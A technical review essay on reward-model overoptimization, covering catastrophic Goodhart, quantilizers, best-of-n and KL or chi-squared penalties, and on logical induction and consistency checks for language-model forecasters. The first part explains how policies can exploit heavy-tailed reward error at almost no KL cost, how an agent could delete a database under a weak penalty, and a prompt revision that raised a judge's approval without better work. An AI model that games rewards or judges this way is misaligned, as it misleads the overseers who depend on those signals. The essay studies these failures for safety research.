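Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied reward models with heavy-tailed error. They wrote the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a reply and X is the error. They proved that if U is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average U and a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero. If V is light-tailed, these policies have no higher true value than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues called this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

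The proof works by making very large errors slightly more common. If the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x² for every x above 1, the average error is 2. Errors above 1,000 then have a base probability of one in a million and average 2,000. Raising their probability to 1% increases the average error by about 20, with a KL divergence of about 0.08. Errors above a million have a base probability of one in a trillion. Raising their probability to one in 100,000 also adds about 20 to the average, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. Using still larger errors gives the same increase with an even smaller KL divergence. A 0.01-quantilizer can raise the average error in this example from 2 to 20 at most, because it can't make any reply more than 100 times as likely.

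This argument is about distributions of rewards, but Kwa and colleagues showed that it also applies to a language model choosing one token at a time. Each token only extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished text, so the model can reproduce any reweighting of whole texts by adjusting its token probabilities.

They also proved that if X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the true value of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty is weakened. Whether the KL penalty can work as intended therefore depends largely on the tails of the error.

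#### Theorems about quantilizers under another name

Kwa and colleagues checked whether their result was specific to KL divergence by studying an optimizer that samples from the base policy but keeps only replies whose proxy reward is at least t. In a footnote, they suggest that this "could model a satisficing agent that takes random acceptable actions". It is also exactly a quantilizer whose q is the base policy's probability of producing a reply that scores at least t.

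They found that tails matter here too. If the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, the average true value returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. Very high scores then nearly always come from large errors, so a reply with such a score is probably of ordinary quality. If both are light-tailed instead, high scores come partly from real quality. For example, if the true value and the error follow the same bell curve around zero, a reply that scores 10 has an average true value of 5.

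In quantilizer terms, lowering q under heavy-tailed error eventually erases any gains. This is consistent with Taylor's bound, which limits harm but does not guarantee any benefit. Kwa and colleagues' theorems add a result about quantilizers that Taylor's bound does not cover, but their reference list includes neither Taylor nor the word "quantilizer". As far as the paper shows, they reached the model independently, though it can accurately be relabeled a quantilizer.

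The independence assumption is a serious weakness, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledged. They gave a counterexample in which the error has light tails and averages zero at every level of true value. True value follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Replies with a true value between −1 and 1 have scores with an error variance of 4, and all other replies have exact scores. As the score threshold rises, nearly all the replies that pass come from the middle range and have large positive errors, so their average true value goes to zero.

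#### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, for Starling, 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked roughly like bell curves, which are light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were light-tailed, but random tokens are a less realistic base policy than a chat model.

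Sampling is a poor way to find extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the base policy, and had a log probability of about −1,340 under the base policy. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13.4 nats and gain about 0.02 in average reward. (They printed 0.026, but their figures give 0.019.) At the same divergence, a quantilizer with q of about 1.6 in a million, which keeps only the highest-scoring replies, would gain far more.

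Catastrophic Goodhart did not appear in these models, though no search can cover all possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues suggested preventing it with light-tailed or bounded rewards. Bounding the reward also makes KL penalties more like quantilizers. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the likelihood ratio of the best KL-penalized policy is at most exp(1/β). Setting β to 1/log(100), about 0.22, then caps every ratio at 100, as a 0.01-quantilizer does.

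Under these conditions, the LessWrong claim is right about the guarantee, at least if training reaches the ideal policy, which it often doesn't. PPO, for example, seems to have trouble achieving the most reward possible at a given KL divergence. Bounding the reward can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues gave the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore very large gains and losses if its designers clipped its reward.

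### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is much closer to quantilizing than a KL penalty is. It returns reply x only if x is among the n draws, which has probability at most n·π₀(x). Every likelihood ratio is therefore at most n, and the expected hidden cost is at most n times the base policy's. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same bound. In the disaster example, the chance that best-of-100 sampling causes a disaster is at most 1 in 10,000 per reply, however badly the reward model ranks the draws.

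Best-of-n sampling can return a mediocre reply if all n draws are mediocre, while an exact quantilizer always samples from its top fraction. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 draws averages about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for a 0.01-quantilizer. This fits Taylor's theorem that a quantilizer gets the most proxy reward under a given cap.

Best-of-n sampling departs less from the base policy on average. If no two replies tie, a reply at the fraction u of the ranking (0 for the worst and 1 for the best) becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives a KL divergence of

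log n − (n − 1)/n

When scores can tie, log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base distribution. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) credits the bound to Beirami and others. For n = 100, the bound is 3.6 nats, compared with 4.6 nats for the 0.01-quantilizer.

To approximate a quantilizer more closely, a developer can draw 1,000 replies and pick one of the ten best at random. Each draw has at most a one-in-ten chance of being chosen, so no reply becomes more than 1,000/10 = 100 times as likely as in a single draw. The developer also doesn't need to estimate the score that marks the top 1%.

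With a reward model and enough computing time, people can therefore build a quantilizer for a language model. However, the cap on probability ratios applies only to the unit they sample. If they choose each step of a long task separately, the ratios multiply across steps, as they do for quantilizers.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that best-of-n sampling is also close to the KL-penalized policy for large n, if rewards are bounded and some regularity conditions hold. The bound matters because best-of-n sampling, like a quantilizer, uses only the order of the rewards. If the best reply's reward rises from 10 to 20, the KL-penalized policy may change substantially, but best-of-n sampling won't change.

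*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* cites work from 2020 and 2021 by Stiennon, Nakano and their co-authors, who used best-of-n sampling to choose among outputs of OpenAI's language models. Counting the draws gives a bound like a quantilizer's 1/q bound, and nobody needed Taylor's theory to use the method. But her theory explains that the bound is useful because it protects against harms that nobody has thought to measure.

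### Penalizing the likelihood ratio itself

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization and proposed a penalty based on χ²-divergence. Apart from a constant shift and scale, χ²-divergence is the average likelihood ratio under the trained policy, whereas KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm. In the disaster example, the 0.01-quantilizer and the policy with a 38% disaster rate have the same KL divergence, but the quantilizer's average ratio is 100 and the other policy's is about 145,000.

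Huang and colleagues were mainly concerned with reward models that learn from a fixed set of human comparisons. Training makes the model's squared error small on average for replies from the base policy, but says little about replies that the base policy rarely produces. The average error under a new policy π is at most

√( average squared error under π₀ × average likelihood ratio of π )

so the χ² penalty limits how much the reward model's accuracy can deteriorate as the policy moves. KL divergence does not have this property. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* had a similar aim, but combined the average error with a quantilizer's 1/q cap.

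The same inequality applies to other kinds of harm, with the squared cost in place of the squared error. This lets us directly compare three ways to limit a policy. The table sets each limit at the value that a 0.01-quantilizer reaches and shows the highest disaster rate possible for any policy within it.

| Limited quantity | Limit | Base rate of one in a million | Base rate of one in a trillion | What must be finite under the base policy |
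|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest likelihood ratio | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | Average cost |
| Average likelihood ratio (χ²) | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | Average squared cost |
| Average log likelihood ratio (KL) | 4.6 | 38 in 100 | 18 in 100 | Average of exp(cost/β), for some β |

The χ² limit is intermediate. When the base rate of disasters is one in a million, it allows a hundred times as many disasters as the cap, but the disaster rate it allows at least falls steadily as the base rate falls.

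Huang and colleagues applied the idea by changing one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the logarithm of the likelihood ratio z, while their version uses z + log z, so large ratios count for much more. They proved that the amount of data their version needs depends on how well the data covers the policy one hopes to match, not on how well it covers every policy the model could reach.

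They credited the underlying principle to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record and assumes the worst about actions the record covers poorly. The principle therefore has a documented origin independent of quantilizers. Taylor also assumed the worst, but about costs that no amount of data on the proxy would reveal.

### Overoptimization with ordinary errors

The best-known measurements of overoptimization come from *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Having people judge every output would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences and optimized policies against the proxies. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score peaked and then fell.

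"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives simple formulas for the change in gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change is about d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling and d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain falls to zero at twice the peak's d, or four times the KL divergence at the peak.

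Kwa and colleagues noticed that these results conflict with their favorable theorem, since reward models seem to be light-tailed but overoptimization still happens. Their preferred explanation is that error and true value are not independent, so a policy that searches for high scores may find features that the reward model rewards but people don't like. They also said that OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

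*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) found the same rise and fall without any training, using best-of-n sampling with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on sets of problems with known answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a mix of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

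These drops are consistent with the cap on likelihood ratios. A small model already gets many problems wrong, and 512 times a common error rate is far above 100%, so the cap does not limit how often the model errs. A quantilizer with q = 1/512 would have the same cap and might well do as badly with the same reward model. The quantilizer guarantee is useful against harms that are rare under the base policy. Overoptimization, as researchers usually measure it, consists largely of ordinary errors becoming more common, which a cap of 512 does almost nothing to prevent.

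Yu and colleagues adjusted the scores instead of limiting the departure. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical replies. A reply with a large prediction error is probably atypical, so they subtracted the error from its score. With both signals combined, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward score and choosing the most typical reply did best, with a peak of 22.9% and a final accuracy of 22.1%, so adding the proxy reward did not help there.

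They found that an existing method, which keeps the distribution of selected replies close to the base policy, was too conservative because it penalizes all unusual replies equally, including good ones. The same objection applies to quantilizers, which limit excellent but rare replies as much as disastrous ones.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, also lowered the reward where it is uncertain, and derived a formula for how far to lower it. If several reward models give different scores r, the adjusted reward is

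−β · log( average of exp(−r/β) )

If eight reward models score a reply at 1 and two score it at −1, the plain average is 0.6, but the adjusted reward with β = 0.5 is about −0.23. A large β brings the adjusted reward close to the plain average, and a β near zero brings it close to the lowest score. The formula comes from imagining an adversary who can shift the reward distribution but incurs a KL penalty. Taylor's argument also involves a worst case, but Hahami and colleagues don't mention her in the text and instead credit work on robust optimization and offline reinforcement learning.

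Wahi concluded more generally that distance from the base policy alone can't rank methods by their vulnerability to reward hacking. A method may move the policy far in a direction where the proxy is accurate, or move it slightly and land on an exploit near the base policy. For example, a proxy that overstates every reply's true reward by the same constant still ranks replies perfectly, so no amount of best-of-n sampling does any damage.

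### Distance from what?

All these limits also depend on which distributions a developer compares. In *Preventing reward hacking with occupancy measure regularization* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan showed that a KL penalty on an agent's actions can be ineffective. They proposed instead to regularize the agent's occupancy measure, which is how often it visits each state.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and, halfway through, deletes a database, which the base policy would do at that point once in a million runs. If the agent otherwise copies the base policy, its KL divergence from that policy averages only about 0.014 nats per step. But the KL divergence between the shares of time the two policies spend with and without the database is about 6.6 nats, because the agent spends half its time in a state the base policy almost never reaches. The policy discussed earlier for harm that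 adds up over time also limits how often an agent visits each state, but it limits the largest ratio to the base policy's frequency, not an average. Kwa and colleagues pointed out that switching to occupancy measures (how often a policy visits each state) does not fix the heavy-tail problem if the distance is still KL.

A developer may also measure the agent's distance from the wrong policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a base policy that is only a learned imitation of a trusted one. Training an imitator keeps the KL divergence from the trusted policy to the imitator small, which mostly ensures that the imitator does what the trusted policy does, but not that it avoids everything the trusted policy avoids. If a trusted person never takes some action and the imitator gives it a probability of one in 10,000, that divergence is only about 0.0001. But an agent that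 stays close to the imitator may take the action fairly often.

This affects quantilizers just as much. A 0.01-quantilizer over the same imitator could take the action one time in a hundred and still satisfy the 1/q bound. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* includes a test with Mixtral-8x7B, then a strong open language model. The model tended not to assign very low probability to simple behaviors, and an agent trained with a KL penalty toward it exploited this. The suggested alternative is an imitator that asks for help when uncertain.

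Carey gave a different version of the LessWrong claim in a short forum post, where he wrote that language models such as GPT-3 can be modeled as quantilizers even without a reward model. A model that imitates human text continues a prompt the way a human document with that opening would. It therefore samples only from documents that begin with the prompt, and each of these becomes 1/q times as likely, where q is the chance that a human would write the prompt.

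Carey concluded that the guarantee is very weak because q is so low. A prompt of 20 tokens, each with a probability of about 3%, has a q of around 10⁻³⁰, so the bound allows harmful documents to become 10³⁰ times as common. Limiting a prompt's length or the number of edits to it does not help much, since, as Wahi noted, a one-line instruction can change a model's behavior substantially. Wahi reported that in one production system, a revised prompt raised an automated judge's approval rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the model was no more precise at finding defects.

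## Logical induction and the work that cites it

Garrabrant and colleagues use "logical uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about facts that thinking alone could settle, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Uncertainty about an unseen coin toss is different, because someone has to look at the coin or a record of the toss to learn the result. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for logical uncertainty.

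The difficulty comes from the rule that if A implies B, then B must be at least as likely as A. Any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, implies every mathematical truth. So if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a reasoner who obeys the rule must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating it. The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950. Later writers, including Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014, proposed relaxing the rule until someone has proved the implication, but this leaves open what the probabilities should be before then.

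Researchers did not agree on what would count as a solution, so they mostly listed properties that a good method should have. Garrabrant and his co-authors collected 17 of these. No method can have them all. For example, a program cannot be consistent in the limit and also become certain of every true general law as it sees more instances. They aimed directly at only two properties, that a program can compute the probabilities and that nobody can exploit them in practice. They proved that ten others follow from these two.

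### From Dutch books to a market

A Dutch book is a set of bets on which one side loses money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey (1931) and Bruno de Finetti (1937) defended the rules of probability by arguing that someone whose probabilities break them would accept the losing side of a Dutch book.

Suppose a reasoner has to buy and sell shares in mathematical statements at prices equal to its probabilities. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner prices a conjecture at 60 cents and its negation at 50 cents. A trader sells one share of each and collects $1.10. Exactly one of the shares will pay out, so the trader owes $1 and keeps 10 cents whether or not the conjecture is true. If the reasoner never corrects its prices, the trader can repeat the sale every day and make $100 in 1,000 days. If the prices were 50 and 40 cents, the trader would buy both shares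 for 90 cents instead.

Taken strictly, this standard makes everyone irrational, because a trader who has calculated the digit of π can take money from anyone who has not. Hacking and the philosopher Ellery Eells had called for a weaker version, and Garrabrant and colleagues supplied one by limiting the traders. In their version, a reasoner may lose money to traders with unlimited computing power, but traders who have to work quickly can win only a limited amount from it.

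Their market runs forever, one day at a time. On each day n it has a price between 0 and 1 for every statement in some formal language. A separate process slowly releases theorems, for example every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A trader is a program that decides on day n how many shares to buy or sell, and its running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

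Many statements will never be proved or refuted, so the definition needs a way to value shares that may never pay out. The shares are valued under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems released so far, using only the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a trader buys ten shares of one statement at 20 cents each and ten of another at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. If the process then releases a proof that at least one of the two is true, the shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment, even if neither statement is ever proved on its own.

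A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings, over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. The lower limit rules out a gambler who doubles the stake after every loss, since that strategy can make unlimited gains only by risking unlimited losses. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

#### Prices that refer to themselves

Traders' orders must also change continuously with the prices, because some statements are about the market itself, such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and a trader should buy it. Otherwise it is false and the trader should sell. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would make it stop trading. A trader whose orders change continuously must have a price at which it neither buys nor sells. The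 price of such a statement ends up close to 50 cents. Reflective oracles handle a similar circularity with random answers.

### How the algorithm works

The algorithm in *Logical Induction* has three steps, which it repeats every day.

1. It lists all efficient traders in a fixed order and, on day n, considers the first n. It makes many copies of each, and scales back the trades of each copy so that the copy can never lose more than a set budget of b dollars.
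2. It adds all the copies together into one large trader, giving the copy of trader number k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b).
3. It searches through possible prices until it finds some at which the combined trader would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on that day's trades, whatever turns out to be true.

The daily gains in step 3 add up to less than $1 over all time. The copies can lose at most $2 between them, after weighting. If one copy made a profit of G, the combined trader would therefore have at least 2^(−k−b)·G − 2, and this cannot exceed 1. It follows that

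G ≤ 3 · 2^(k+b)

so no trader can profit without limit.

The limit can still be enormous. Trader number 10 with a budget of $5 could make up to 3 × 2^15 dollars, or about $98,000. For trader number 100 with the same budget, the limit is about 10^32 dollars. The proof guarantees only that every efficient trader's winnings eventually stop growing.

### What follows from the criterion

Most of the proofs in *Logical Induction* suppose that the prices lack some desirable property, then construct a trader that would get rich as a result. For example, the price of each statement must settle down, because if it kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high one. In the limit, theorems have a price of 1, contradictions have a price of 0, and the prices of all other statements obey the rules of probability.

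A logical inductor can also give a statement a high price before it has been proved, which a computer that only lists proofs can't do. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. For any particular input, running the program proves it, though that may take longer than the age of the universe. The inductor's price on day n for "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these statements below, say, 95 cents, wait for the proofs, and collect $1 each time. Garrabrant and colleagues compared this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

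When no efficient trader can find a pattern in the truth of a sequence of statements, their prices approach the fraction that are true. For example, if nobody can quickly predict a certain sequence of very late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for digits far along the sequence, long before anyone can compute them.

These properties hold eventually, but there is no general way to find out when. Suppose a program could take any statement and any price below $1, and name a day after which the statement, if it were a theorem, would always cost more than that price. One could then decide whether a statement is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking its price after the days named for prices closer and closer to $1. If the statement is a theorem, the search will find a proof. If it is not, its price has a limit below $1, so it will fail one of the checks.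 But no procedure can correctly decide whether every statement of arithmetic is a theorem, so no such program exists.

Each day also takes a great deal of computation. To test a set of prices, the algorithm checks the combined trader's gains under every assignment of true and false to the statements involved. A hundred statements have 2^100, or about 10^30, assignments, and the algorithm may try many sets of prices before one passes. Garrabrant and his co-authors gave no running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. They wrote that they had "optimized our definitions for the theoretical clarity of results rather than for the efficiency" of their algorithms. They also noted that their algorithm does not decide which questions are worth thinking about.

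The bigger obstacle to applying the theory to a real system may be that the criterion does not constrain prices over any finite period. If the first billion days of a logical inductor's prices were replaced with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor. So no finite set of a language model's answers can satisfy or violate the criterion. Later researchers could use the definition and the proof methods, but they could not directly test whether a model met the criterion.

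### Betting on claims that no one can settle

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) starts with a problem in prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if some event happens. A market can handle "Bob will die" by paying $1 per share when he dies, and "Bob is immortal" by paying $1 at once and asking for it back if he dies. Neither method works for the twin prime conjecture, which holds that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by two, because no finite search for such pairs could prove or refute it.

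Checking such claims up to a limit, and then repeatedly raising the limit, can give the wrong answer however high the limit goes. For example, the claim that some number is at least as large as every other number is false, but it is true of the numbers up to any limit. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proved that once the language includes claims with four alternating layers of "for every" and "there is", no computable rule for valuing shares always approaches $1 for true claims and $0 for false ones.

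Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh used a game based on work by the logician Jaakko Hintikka. Someone who holds a share in a "for every" claim has to exchange it for particular cases that an opponent chooses. Someone who holds a share in a "there is" claim may exchange it for cases of their own choosing. For example, the twin prime conjecture claims that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by two. If the opponent names 1,000, the holder can answer with 1,019 and 1,021 and collect the dollar. The share's price measures what traders would pay to play this game, so it depends on whether they can find examples, which may be hard even when the claim is true. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh connected this to constructivism, a school in the philosophy of mathematics that ties truth to what people can construct or prove.

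They called logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty and presented their own framework as an alternative to it. They objected that logical induction makes no use of the relationship between a general claim and its instances. They also objected that it takes one formal theory as given, so it cannot explain why anyone should trust that theory, and that it does not extend easily to claims outside formal logic.

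Despite these criticisms, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh kept much of the construction. Their market participants are also efficient programs, which enter one by one with a finite total amount of money, and a single aggregate trader again represents them all. Their paper restates the logical induction algorithm and sketches the proof that nobody can exploit it. This is a *technical use* of logical induction, although the game that solves their main problem comes from Hintikka.

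### Choosing actions instead of prices

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer studied decision-making in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of choices, and each time it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. It competes with hypotheses, which are efficient programs that recommend an option and predict its reward.

The agent must meet two conditions. Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it by taking the actions it recommends, and may reject it only if the actual rewards fall far enough short of the predictions.

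For example, the agent might choose every day between a sure 40 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some distant digit of π is even. Suppose a hypothesis recommends the ticket and values it at 50 cents. An agent that would otherwise always take the 40 cents has to test the hypothesis by choosing the ticket repeatedly. If the digits are as unpredictable as they seem, the tickets will pay 50 cents on average, as predicted, and the agent can no longer justify ignoring the hypothesis.

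This theory resembles logical induction in how it defines rationality, since both require a reasoner to hold up against every efficient rival over unlimited time. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh cite both works as examples of markets whose participants are programs. The agent does not need a logical inductor's prices, and it would still be well defined if nobody had proved that logical inductors exist. But the theory's central definition draws on logical induction's approach, so this is more than a passing citation and is best classed as a borderline *technical use*.

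### Heuristic estimators

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, has studied the closely related question of how mathematicians make good estimates without proofs. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu wrote about it in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). For example, a number near N is prime with a probability of roughly 1 in log N. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, there should be about 6,200 twin prime pairs below a million. But they aren't independent, because if x is odd, so is x + 2. Correcting for this and for similar effects of other small primes raises the estimate to about 8,250, and the true number is 8,169.

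ARC wanted a "heuristic estimator", a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of such arguments and returns an estimate. The estimator should revise its estimate sensibly when given a new argument, such as the one about odd numbers.

A heuristic estimator and a logical inductor both give provisional answers to mathematical questions. A logical inductor finds patterns by itself, over unlimited time, because traders that bet on them make money. A heuristic estimator has no traders and must be given the arguments it uses. It should also give a sensible answer at once, which the logical induction criterion does not require.

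An estimator of this kind can be defined without logical induction, so this is not a technical use of it. Christiano was working on the problem before logical induction existed, and Garrabrant and colleagues cite his 2014 work as one of the earlier proposals. ARC's work and logical induction address the same problem and involve some of the same people, but the idea of estimating by assuming independence comes from number theory.

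### Checking forecasts for consistency

The experiments closest to the market idea concern forecasts of real events. Nobody can grade a language model's prediction about 2028 until then, but if the model gives the Democratic and Republican candidates a 60% chance each of winning the same election, anyone can see the mistake immediately.

Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this into a measurement. They took forecasting questions, used GPT-4o to write logically related ones, and asked a model to forecast each separately. They then calculated how much an arbitrageur, a trader who profits from inconsistent prices, was guaranteed to make from the forecasts.

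They could not use fixed prices, because an arbitrageur could then make unlimited money from any inconsistency by trading more. They used a market maker whose prices move as people trade, an idea they took from the economist Robin Hanson. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the claim turns out to be true. The inconsistency score is the largest profit that the arbitrageur can guarantee. For a question with forecast a and its negation with forecast b, the score is

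−2 · log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

With the forecasts from the earlier example, 0.6 and 0.5, the arbitrageur moves the prices to about 0.55 and 0.45 and makes a guaranteed profit of about one cent. Paleka and his co-authors set their threshold for failure at this score, 0.01. An inconsistency of the same size scores higher when a forecast is close to 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.1 in total, but they score about 0.057, because the difference between 1% and 11% matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

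They used one set of 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and another of 1,000 questions that they generated from news articles. All the questions had known answers, so the researchers could compare consistency with accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. Most models answered 5,000 groups of related questions, 500 for each of ten checks.

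The table shows how strongly the inconsistency score on each check correlated with the Brier score. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The last column shows how often o1-mini, then a recent reasoning model from OpenAI, failed the check on the questions from forecasting sites.

| Check | What should hold | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini failures |
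|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | Equivalent questions get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, then Q is at least as likely | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% |
| And-or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% |
| And | "P and Q" is within the limits that P and Q set | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% |
| Or | "P or Q" is within the limits that P and Q set | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% |
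| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% |
| Expected evidence | P equals its average over Q and not-Q | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% |
| All checks together | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The checks that involve conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best. The simplest check, negation, had a negative correlation on the news questions. A second inconsistency measure, which allows for random noise in forecasts, had higher overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

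These figures are weaker evidence than they look. They come from at most 14 forecasters, because Paleka and colleagues left out any that did worse than always answering 50%. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the overall figures for the arbitrage score. Some of the ten checks would probably have looked impressive by chance, although the conditional ones did well on both sets of questions.

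#### Making a forecaster consistent

The calculation also produces corrected forecasts, such as 0.55 and 0.45 in the example. Paleka and his co-authors used this to build a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini a question and some related ones, then returns the corrected answer. They could apply the correction up to four times in a row.

This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably make them more accurate or more consistent on other checks. Paleka and his co-authors noted that a forecaster can pass the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks by answering 50% to everything.

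A logical inductor cannot do this. If it priced every theorem at 50 cents, traders would buy theorems, wait for the proofs and get rich. Traders can exploit disagreements between prices, and also disagreements between prices and newly proved theorems. The ten checks cover only disagreements between forecasts. They can show that a set of forecasts contains an error, but not which forecast is wrong, so a correction that moves the forecasts toward each other may make a good one worse.

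The team also suggested training a model to pass the checks, but warned that it might learn to satisfy them without forecasting any better. To prevent this, they proposed an adversary that looks for checks the model will probably fail. Such an adversary would be somewhat closer to the traders in logical induction, which can use any efficient strategy instead of ten fixed ones.

#### Where the checks came from

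Paleka and colleagues do not cite Garrabrant and his co-authors, nor do they cite Ramsey or de Finetti directly. They write that their arbitrage score "may be seen as being motivated by Dutch Book Arguments" and refer readers to Susan Vineberg's encyclopedia article on the subject. They credit Hanson for the market maker and *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), by Lukas Fluri, Paleka and Florian Tramèr, for the general approach. That paper tested language models' forecasts for consistency, using a separate improvised score for each check.

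However, at least one member of the team knew logical induction well. Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, who developed the checks and scores with Paleka and came up with the self-correcting forecaster, had restated the logical induction algorithm in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* ten months earlier. He may well have had it in mind, but the scores need only Hanson's market maker and the Dutch-book idea, not logical induction.

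The checks were therefore developed independently and are not an application of logical induction. The two are similar because both descend from the same argument, which treats probabilities as prices and looks for sure profits. Garrabrant and his co-authors described their criterion as a weakening of Ramsey and de Finetti's, and they also credited earlier work by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock (2012) on learning from prediction markets.

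### Consistency in training and elicitation

Several other methods use consistency to get better answers out of language models when nobody can provide correct ones. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and three co-authors looked inside a model for a signal that behaves like a probability of truth. For each question, they required the signals for "yes" and "no" to add up to about 1. They also penalized signals that stayed near 50% for both, because answering 50% to everything would otherwise meet the first requirement.

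Burns also worked on *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues. Their method searches for a set of mutually predictable labels, meaning that a model can predict each label from all the others. It also penalizes logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same math problem as correct. Without this penalty, the search could give every example the same label, which would be perfectly predictable but useless.

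Neither of these methods makes technical use of logical induction. They use the simplest of the consistency rules and need no traders or prices. A logical inductor would obey the same rules in the limit, but so would any other sensible assignment of probabilities. Burns worked on both methods, so the later one may have drawn on the earlier one instead.

"Consistency training" often has a different meaning. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind trained models to respond to a prompt in the same way when someone adds irrelevant text to it, such as the user's own opinion or a wrapper meant to get around safety rules. This method shares only the word "consistency" with logical induction, because it requires a model's behavior to stay the same and does not involve probabilities. A model could meet this requirement perfectly while giving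 a statement and its negation a 90% chance each, as long as it did so every time.

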